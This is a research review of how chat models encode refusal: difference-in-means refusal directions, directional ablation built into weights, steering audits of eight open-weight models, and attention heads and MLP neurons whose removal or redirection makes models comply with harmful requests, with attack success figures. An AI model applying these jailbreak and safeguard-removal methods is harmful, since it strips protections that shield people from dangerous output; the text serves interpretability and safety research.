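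Predicting a harmful answer is a different task from detecting a harmful request. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained separate probes for the two tasks on four chat models. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B refused a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the request probe correctly rated the request as harmful (0.998), and the response probe correctly rated a harmful answer as unlikely (0.069).

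On new requests, the response probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.889 for Qwen3 8B, before the model had produced a single token of its answer. Among harmful requests alone, the Llama figure was still 0.973, so the probe was not merely detecting harmfulness again. (Graders supplied the labels, so their errors are in these figures too. An earlier round of the work also had item numbers in the prompts that partly gave away the labels, which the researchers fixed.)

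The activations at the end of a prompt therefore carry information about what the model is about to do. This is still a correlation, and an attacker with the weights can disrupt it. Li and colleagues altered activations to fool their earlier probes and reversed the rankings in all ten configurations they tested.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. They had noticed that chat models refuse much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that refusal is encoded at those tokens.

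Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so their mistakes (harmful requests they answer and harmless ones they refuse) help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes clustered by whether the request was harmful, and answered harmful requests lay near refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, and answered harmful requests lay near answered harmless ones.

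Zhao and colleagues then extracted one direction at each position. Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they represent separate concepts. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions at the same layer, first over all the prompt's tokens and then at its last token only. The results were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), yet each still separated harmful from harmless requests well on the activations used to fit the other. Some of the angle may just reflect the choice of tokens.

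Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell the two apart. They gave the model a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. The unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

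A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary, objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The reader argued that if the refusal direction produced refusal, the model should decline to answer at all. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may simply promote the tokens that begin refusals. They added that if the model were not limited to two answers, it would sometimes refuse outright and sometimes give an answer similar to "No".

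The objection weakens the refusal half of the result more than the harmfulness half, because a direction that only triggered refusals should not make a model say "Certainly".

Because harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, a jailbreak can get a request past refusal while the model still registers it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the answer begins. Which pattern is more common probably depends on the jailbreak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that retraining a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal, much as removing refusal had little effect on Llorente-Saguer's probes.

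### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues had run the main causal test a year earlier, in June 2024, on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They found the direction by subtraction, a method known as difference in means. For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

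$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}$ is the average activation for harmful requests at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$ is the average for harmless ones. The token positions are those of the template tokens after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each candidate on a small separate set of requests and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

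Removal, or directional ablation, takes away whatever part of an activation lies along the chosen direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose that activations had two entries instead of thousands, and that the harmful average was (4, 3) and the harmless average (3, 1). The difference in means is then (1, 2). Now take a new harmful request with the activation (5, 5). To see how many copies of (1, 2) it contains, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up, and divide by the same sum for (1, 2) with itself:

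$$\frac{5\cdot 1 + 5\cdot 2}{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2} = \frac{15}{5} = 3$$

Subtracting three copies of (1, 2) from (5, 5) leaves (2, −1). The result has no component along (1, 2), since $2\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 2 = 0$, and the component at right angles to it is unchanged. The researchers removed the refusal direction this way at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could restore it. An attacker can also make the effect permanent by building the same projection into the weights.

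Addition is simpler. Adding (1, 2) to the harmless average (3, 1) gives the harmful average, (4, 3). For this, the researchers changed only the layer the direction came from, but again at all token positions.

The example also shows a flaw in the method. The harmless average, (3, 1), already contains one copy of (1, 2), so removing that direction also changes harmless requests, moving their average to (2, −1). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of the edit and points to models of refusal that account for this offset in the harmless average. In the example, such a correction would remove only the excess over the harmless average, taking (5, 5) to (3, 1).

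Arditi and colleagues used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench to test removing the direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. The researchers then tested adding the direction on 100 harmless instructions, which the models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and described yoga as potentially dangerous.

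Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. Even a highly accurate probe cannot establish either of these.

### The system prompt, and the cost to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues also tested the permanent version of the edit on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table below repeats the Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B results mentioned earlier. The contrast between the families also appears in the larger models.

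| Model | Unmodified, default prompt | Edited, default prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column is the right one for estimating misuse, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the default prompt that makes the edited Llama 2 70B look safe.

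The middle column shows that the edited Llama 2 models still refused most of the requests when given the safety instructions, even though they could no longer represent the refusal direction in their residual streams. Something other than that direction must have produced those refusals. The original paper therefore already contained evidence against the idea that all refusal depends on one direction.

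Removing the direction did little damage to the other abilities the researchers measured. They compared the largest model in each of the five families with its edited version on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and every change was between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers thought a change there was unsurprising because some of the test's categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

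The drop is larger in some newer models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that TruthfulQA scores fell from 52.8 to 48.7 for Llama 3 8B, from 63.1 to 58.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 70.8 to 63.3 for Qwen 2.5 14B. When they instead removed a different direction, found by another method, the 14B model scored 67.9. So part of the loss comes from the choice of direction, not from the loss of refusal itself.

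### More directions than one

Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector and used gradients to adjust it so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests, adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it would leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions worked about as well as difference-in-means directions when removed, and better on average when the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount of the direction.

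They then searched for whole regions of such directions. An $N$-dimensional cone contains every combination of $N$ basis vectors with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone is a wedge that includes (1, 2) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1). If the wedge is a refusal cone, an attacker can suppress refusal by removing any direction inside it. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

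A cone of refusal directions might be a single mechanism that responds to many slightly different changes to the activations, even if the directions chosen from it are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two orthogonal directions and found that the other also became weaker in later layers, because those layers use the output of earlier ones. They therefore set the stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer they checked.

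Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search may have missed mechanisms that look different, because the researchers trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the original direction.

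Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harmful content such as hate speech or help with crime, while others concerned questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or requests that treat it as a person with a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

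These directions differed from one another much more than their effects did. Whichever one the researchers added to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen 7B, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, along nearly the same curve. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from a statement of policy to a request for more context. Joad and colleagues traced this pattern using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of recurring components. They found a core of components common to many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a topic or style.

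Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanising requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. The direction researchers find therefore depends on which refusals they average over, and a model may still decline nonsensical questions after losing its "refusal direction".

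### The same request in another format or language

If the direction tracked only how harmful a request is, rewording the request without changing its content should have little effect on the direction's activation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, by comparing the original questions with open-ended versions that left out the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of open-ended attempts and Qwen3 8B about 1%. The models refused almost none of the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that Llama refused most of the time when they were open-ended.

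For those often-refused questions, the cosine between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. It was about 0.03 for harmless control prompts and about 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. The multiple-choice versions therefore scored close to harmless prompts, and even the open-ended versions scored far below plainly harmful ones. In Qwen3 8B, the open-ended versions also scored higher than the multiple-choice ones, but the difference was small and noisy, based on only 67 refused questions, and Epifantsev and colleagues call it suggestive.

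The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, rather than the answer options. This instruction cut Llama's probability of opening with the usual first word of a refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05, and Qwen3 responded in the same way. Switching off the attention heads that favour answer letters restored a little of that probability in Llama and almost none in Qwen3. In safety testing, a multiple-choice score on dangerous topics therefore measures what a model knows and is weak evidence of what it would refuse.

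Changing the language has a less consistent effect. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 other languages. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 9.6%, 23.4% and 74.0%, respectively.

Removing the direction computed from English requests also increased compliance in the other languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests did the same, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refuse. The direction therefore can't represent only English apology words. Even in Yoruba, where there was little refusal to remove, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%.

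*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) investigated why the models refuse so little in Yoruba even though the refusal direction is present. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the multilingual model Aya in 18 languages. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even under conditions in which the models often complied. The information was present but did not move the activations far enough along the refusal direction. For Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy fell to near chance in the late layers, so there was less information to trigger refusal.

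Ifebi and colleagues also fitted five-dimensional cones and found that only the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests well across languages. They fitted these cones to stored activations and did not run the models with the directions removed, so this is the kind of evidence a probe gives. Their success rates also need care because they count any reasonably coherent answer that isn't a refusal. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B has a rate of 98% in Scottish Gaelic, the language in which Souly and colleagues found GPT-4's compliant answers mostly vacuous.

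Translated benchmarks also carry over English-language ideas of harm. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that what a model should refuse can vary with culture and law.

### An audit of eight models

Researchers can also use steering, the addition of a vector to the activations, to compare how easily different models can be jailbroken. Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models this way in *Breaking Bad*, work they presented at a 2025 workshop. They used two methods. Universal Steering trains a classifier on labelled prompts, uses the direction to which its predictions are most sensitive, and steers every layer. Representation Engineering uses the direction along which the differences between contrasting prompts vary most, and steers only selected layers.

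In both, the model goes on refusing if researchers steer too weakly and produces gibberish if they steer too strongly. Agarwal and colleagues used 10 requests to search for a strength in between, then tested it on 100 others. The chatbot Grok-4 wrote the requests and graded the answers as refusal, gibberish, redirection or compliance. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to grade them. The table gives the share of compliant answers.

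| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Both methods jailbroke both Llama models. Agarwal and colleagues call GPT-oss 120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, robust because they found no steering strength at which it stopped refusing without producing gibberish. That label calls for caution, because three models in the rows below it would also have seemed robust to an auditor who used only one method. Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4 3.8B would have seemed robust under Universal Steering, and Phi-4 14B under Representation Engineering, but in each case the other method succeeded on more than half of the requests.

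GPT-oss 120B resisted two methods over a wide range of strengths, more than any other model in the table did. But both methods add a vector to the activations, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed a direction from every layer. A model that stops functioning when a vector is added might still function when a direction is projected out.

### Which parts of the claim survive

"Refusal is mediated by a single direction" can mean that removing one direction is enough to stop most safety refusals, or that only one such direction exists. Experiments on text models support the first reading across families, sizes and languages, as long as nobody adds strong safety instructions back to the prompt. The cones and the independent directions rule out the second reading, though Joad and colleagues' results are consistent with a weaker version of it, in which many directions contribute to one shared tendency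 to refuse.

The evidence that refusal depends on a direction in the activations is weaker outside text. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a direction made the models' first token lean towards compliance, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to none in another. A shift in the first token is easy to measure, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer follows.

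Researchers have not settled what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues said it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Later evidence, including Zhao and colleagues' test with the two permitted answers and the effect of multiple-choice format, suggests that it is closer to refusal than to harm. The researchers in the audio study also interpreted their direction as linked to refusal and not specific to harmfulness.

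According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a researcher named Petrov found that the difference in means gave no working refusal direction when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones. If that holds up, the method's success may depend partly on comparing requests on different topics, such as harmful ones about weapons and fraud with harmless ones about recipes and travel. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a preprint on models of at most 14 billion parameters.

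Methods of measuring causal effects disagree. Li and colleagues applied three of them to safety-related directions in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between the effect sizes from every pair of methods, and no model family met that requirement. A successful removal therefore shows that a direction matters for refusal, but doesn't reliably measure how much of the mechanism the direction captures. It also doesn't show which parts of the model write the direction.

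## Which attention heads refusal depends on

Some parts of the model must write the refusal direction into the residual stream. Attention heads are the obvious candidates because only they can carry information from the words of a request to the template tokens where Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction.

The results conflict. In some studies, changing one head or a handful makes a model comply with most harmful requests. In another, refusal breaks down completely only after changes to about 300 heads. In a third experiment, researchers switched off the twenty heads ranked highest by their measure, and the models refused almost as often as before. The studies differ in how they choose heads and in how they "switch off" a head, which may matter just as much.

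### Scoring one head at a time

The best-known case for a few heads comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They worked with Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, two chat models built on the same pretrained Llama 2. For one harmful request, they compute the model's probabilities for the next token, ablate a single head, compute the probabilities again and measure how far the two sets differ:

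$$\text{score}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p'\big) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{p'_v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the intact model assigns to token $v$ after request $q$, and $p'_v$ is the same probability with head $h$ ablated. The score is 0 if the ablation changes nothing.

Suppose that a model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time, with "Sure" 5% of the time and with a nonsense word 5% of the time. If ablating one head jailbreaks the model by changing these figures to 50%, 45% and 5%, the score for that head is about 0.42. Ablating a different head might instead make the model produce nonsense, changing the figures to 50%, 5% and 45%, but that head would get the same score.

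Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform, and most heads so dispensable, that a large change probably means a shift towards compliance. This seems to hold for Llama 2. But when Chu and colleagues applied the score to Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, attack success on AdvBench fell from 1.7% to 0% for Qwen and from 35.6% to 0.4% for Mistral, and the edits impaired the models' normal functioning. The score had apparently picked out heads that these models need to write sensible text.

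Zhou and colleagues ablate attention heads in two ways. The first multiplies a head's query matrix by a tiny number, which pushes all its attention scores close to zero, so softmax spreads the weight evenly. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but after this change each weight is about 0.33. The head still writes a vector to the residual stream, but the vector is a plain average over all the tokens so far, so a harmful word like "rob" counts no more than "a". The second method multiplies the value matrix by the tiny number, which leaves the attention weights unchanged but shrinks the head's output almost to zero, making it nearly the same as the usual kind of ablation, which sets the output to zero.

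For each request, "On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety" scored all the heads and flattened the attention weights of the highest-scoring one. Attack success rose from 4% to 64% for Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% for Vicuna, although one head makes up only about 0.006% of the parameters. The chosen head can change from request to request, so these figures do not show that refusal in general depends on any particular head.

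To look for such a head, they use another score, computed over a whole set of harmful requests. They stack the top-layer activations for all the requests into a matrix, extract the main patterns of variation with a standard technique (singular value decomposition), and repeat this with a head ablated. The score is

$$\text{score}(Q, h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \phi_r$$

where $\phi_r$ is the $r$-th of the angles between the main patterns before and after. If the ablation leaves the patterns alone, every angle is 0. To build a group of heads, the researchers keep the highest-scoring head ablated, score all the others again, add the best one, and so on up to five.

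In Llama 2, head 26 of layer 2 ranked first. Flattening the single best head raised attack success by 63 percentage points on MaliciousInstruct and 58 on JailbreakBench, and flattening three heads raised it by 72 and 68. Larger groups did slightly worse because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers count as a failed attack. They also flattened each of the 1,024 heads individually, and most made hardly any difference. Flattening one fixed head in Llama 2 works nearly as well as choosing a head separately for each request. The effect is smaller in Vicuna, where flattening the best single head added only 13 and 24 points.

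In Llama 2, the gain in attack success varied greatly with the kind of ablation. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, over groups of one to five heads.

| How Zhou and colleagues chose the heads | What they did to them | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole dataset | Flattened attention | +68 | +63 |
| Over the whole dataset | Shrank output | +2 | 0 |
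| For each request | Flattened attention | +46 | +50 |
| For each request | Shrank output | +22 | +30 |

The ten highest-ranked heads under each kind of ablation also overlap very little, so the rows probably compare different heads as well as different edits. Zhou and colleagues take the result to mean that the important heads pick out signs of harm in the request, which a head can no longer do when its attention is spread evenly.

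The headline figure comes from tests without a system prompt. The aim was to find heads responsible for the model's own refusals, and a system prompt with safety instructions can produce refusals even in a pretrained model with no safety training. With Llama 2's official template and a one-line system prompt, flattening a head raised attack success from 0% to somewhat over 30%, about half the headline figure.

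They also graded by refusal keywords, which gave a success rate of 59% for Llama 2 on AdvBench. Chu and colleagues ran the method themselves, graded with the HarmBench classifier, and got 33%. The different graders probably explain part of the gap, but the two runs may have differed in other ways.

### Choosing heads together

Scoring heads one by one can miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to trigger a refusal, the model still refuses when only one is ablated, so both look unimportant.

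Chu and colleagues therefore choose heads jointly. They assign every head a selection probability, draw many random sets of heads, and replace the outputs of the selected heads while the model answers. A head's probability rises if replacing it tends to bring the answer closer in meaning to a harmful target answer. Finally, they rank all heads by probability. They run the procedure with two kinds of replacement, setting a head's output to zero or substituting its average output over harmful instructions.

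Replacing the top 1% of attention heads (about 10 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B) was enough to raise attack success to 50% or more in most of the four models tested. The rate kept rising until about 30% of heads had been replaced (about 307 in Llama 3.1 8B), then levelled off. It rose more gradually in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the other models, which suggests that Qwen's refusals depend on more heads.

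The researchers also tracked how Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help with identity theft as they set more and more of its attention heads to zero.

| Heads set to zero | Share of all heads | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Refused and offered advice on protecting one's own identity |
| 160 | 16% | Said it couldn't help, then gave some help anyway |
| 320 | 31% | Complied in full, after a warning |
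| 640 | 63% | Wrote disconnected phrases |
| 1,024 | 100% | Produced fragments and stray symbols |

This is a single example, but the general measurements fit it. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, stayed stable up to about 30% of heads and rose sharply after that. At 640 heads the model can no longer write, so the attack success rate starts to drop in some models even though they haven't become safe again.

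"Complete breakdown" at 30% means that the success rate stopped rising, sometimes below 100%. The best rate on AdvBench was 96% for Llama 3.1 8B and 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. AdvBench includes the 100 requests the researchers used to choose the heads, so StrongREJECT is the fairer test. On StrongREJECT, Llama 3.1 reached 92% or 97%; the paper gives both figures.

Chu and colleagues conclude that roughly a third of all heads encode safety, but their evidence shows only that replacing the top 307 heads is enough to make the model comply. Many of those heads could make no difference. The method also searches for sets of heads that produce harmful answers. With about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 heads out of 1,024, it may find a set that makes the model comply even if those heads have little to do with refusal in ordinary use. As a control, the researchers substituted random numbers, or average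 outputs from harmless instructions. These raised attack success only slightly, so the effect does not come from disturbing the heads in just any way.

Searches using the two kinds of replacement selected largely different heads in all four models. Chu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two separate safety pathways. It might also mean that many different sets of heads would work and each search found one of them. Running the same search twice with different random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations. If those two runs also selected largely different heads, the low overlap between the two kinds of replacement would be weak evidence for separate pathways.

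### Removing heads and redirecting their attention

In contrast to both of these results, Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found heads that looked important for safety and that their models could do without. They reasoned that a model can follow safety instructions only if it attends to them, so they ranked heads by attention to the system prompt:

$$\text{SAS}^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\sum_{j \in S} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

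$A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$, $O$ is the set of answer tokens, and $S$ is the set of system prompt tokens. The score is therefore the average share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt. The highest score was 0.59 in Llama 3 8B, 0.74 in Mistral 7B and 0.79 in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3, nine of the twenty highest-scoring heads were in the first layer.

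The researchers set the outputs of the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads to zero and gave each model 50 HarmBench requests. Llama 3 had refused 49 of them before the ablation and stopped refusing one. Mistral stopped refusing one of 39, and Gemma none of 50. The results were the same with 5 heads ablated as with 20. One lost refusal in 49 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%, so the test can't rule out a small effect, but it rules out the kind of collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw.

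The researchers then left the heads in place and added a few optimised tokens to the input. These tokens draw attention in the same layers away from the system prompt. The tokens turned refusals into compliance for 60 of 200 requests to Llama 3 and 72 of 200 to Mistral, but only 2 of 200 to Gemma 2.

Srivastava and Panda explain the contrast by compensation. When a head is silent, the other heads and the MLPs still carry enough of the safety signal for the model to refuse. A redirected head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes information from the wrong tokens, and later layers cannot detect where that information came from.

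The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. Added tokens reach every head and every MLP in the model, so they may have flipped the refusals without involving the twenty heads. In a pilot with ten requests, the researchers also optimised tokens directly for a compliant answer, without considering attention. On Llama 3, these tokens flipped none of the ten refusals, while the attention-based tokens flipped three. On Mistral, both versions flipped four. The evidence that attention is the cause therefore comes mostly from Llama 3, and from very few requests.

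Attention to the system prompt may also be a poor guide to a head's role in safety. Llama 2 refused 96% of harmful requests in tests by Zhou and colleagues that used no system prompt, so a model can refuse without any head attending to one. Many heads also put a lot of weight on the opening tokens of any input. Kwon (2026) had to allow for this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* when matching amounts of attention, because the start-of-text and template tokens attracted far more of it than the tokens under study. System prompts come at the beginning, so the ranking may include heads that attend there whatever the text is. If so, there is no reason to expect that setting those heads to zero would affect refusal, and the lack of an effect can be explained without compensation.

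Kwon also looked for important heads without using any ranking. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 336 heads, zeroing each head in turn never lowered the refusal rate. Kwon suspected a fault in the code, but the model's next-token scores had changed, so the edit was working. Removing all attention from the first layer cut the refusal rate to zero by a keyword count, but the answers to harmful and harmless requests alike were gibberish. In Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, removing attention one layer at a time lowered refusal noticeably only at the first layer, and that removal also made the text less coherent.

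Another experiment by Kwon changes attention directly, rather than by adding tokens. It uses an existing jailbreak that forces the answer to open with words of agreement, which left Qwen 2.5 1.5B refusing only 3% of harmful requests. Preventing the early part of the answer from attending to those opening words raised refusals to 24%. Cutting off the same amount of attention to other tokens had no such effect. Refusal therefore depends on which tokens the heads attend to, though perhaps not for reasons specific to safety. The same cut also sharply reduced harmful content in the pretrained model, which had no safety training and so no safety behavior to restore. Kwon concludes that the jailbreak mostly exploits a general tendency to continue a text in the way it began.

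### Heads that write the refusal direction

The refusal direction offers a more relevant way of choosing heads than attention to the system prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, rank heads by how much of their output lies along it:

$$s_h = \frac{|\mathbf{O}_h \cdot \mathbf{r}|}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

$\mathbf{O}_h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at the last token and $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction. With the direction (1, 2) from the earlier example, a head that adds (2, 4) scores about 4.5 and a head that adds (2, −1) scores 0.

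The researchers ranked heads separately for each of 50 AdvBench requests and masked those at the top. Harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard 3, became much more common. In one published example, Llama 3 8B refused a request about poisoning until they masked 50 heads, about 5% of the total, and then began to comply. At around 200 heads, answers became very short or incoherent. The original Qwen 7B failed in a different way, often replying that it was not sure what the user meant. Such replies made up none of its answers with 50 heads masked, but 36% with 150 masked. They contain an apology, so a keyword grader could easily mistake them for refusals. (The same researchers propose a training method that spreads safety over more heads.)

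Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, needed to suppress far fewer heads to break refusal. They traced the refusal direction backwards through the heads' value and output matrices to find which earlier heads contribute to it. They then compared each head's activity on harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of those refused requests. Some heads, mostly in early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but stopped responding under jailbreaks. Suppressing 8 of these heads raised attack success from 0% to over 95% on requests the model normally refused. Other heads, in the middle layers, kept responding to harm even when a jailbreak succeeded, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can detect harm and still comply.

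Yin and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B is also one of the models in which Srivastava and Panda zeroed 20 heads with almost no effect, so the choice of heads is a likely reason for the conflict. However, Yin and colleagues' comparison groups were small. Of roughly 10,000 attack attempts, only 176 on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2 turned a refusal into compliance, and the heads they identified may be the ones that matter for those particular jailbreaks.

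Even for a single model, the studies name different heads. In Llama 2, Huang and colleagues found that the heads ranking near the top for every request were in layers 12 and 16, whereas Zhou and colleagues singled out a head in layer 2. Both results can be right, because a head in layer 16 can write the refusal direction directly and a head in layer 2 can supply information that later heads need to write it. A score based on direct output will miss the head in layer 2, and one based on the effects of ablation may miss the head in layer 16 if other heads can compensate for its removal.

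### The share of the work done by MLPs

All of these methods look only at attention, but in *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched attention heads and MLP neurons together. They attached an on-off switch to every unit of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then used gradients to find a small set of units, or "circuit", whose removal stops the model from refusing but leaves its other abilities mostly intact.

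For Llama 3.1 8B, removing 3.03% of heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of neurons raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents which was not used in the search, attack success rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 5.5 points.

The researchers then repeated the search with only one type of unit.

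| What Yu and colleagues removed from Llama 3.1 8B | Heads | Neurons | Attack success | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | −5.5 |
| Heads only | 8.89% | none | 60.2% | −10.4 |
| Neurons only | none | 0.32% | 96.1% | −5.5 |

Removing 91 heads reduced refusal less and damaged general knowledge more than removing about one in every 300 neurons. If refusal mainly depended on attention heads, the results should have been the opposite. The 60.2% is well below what Chu and colleagues achieved on the same model by zeroing heads alone, but they zeroed over three times as many.

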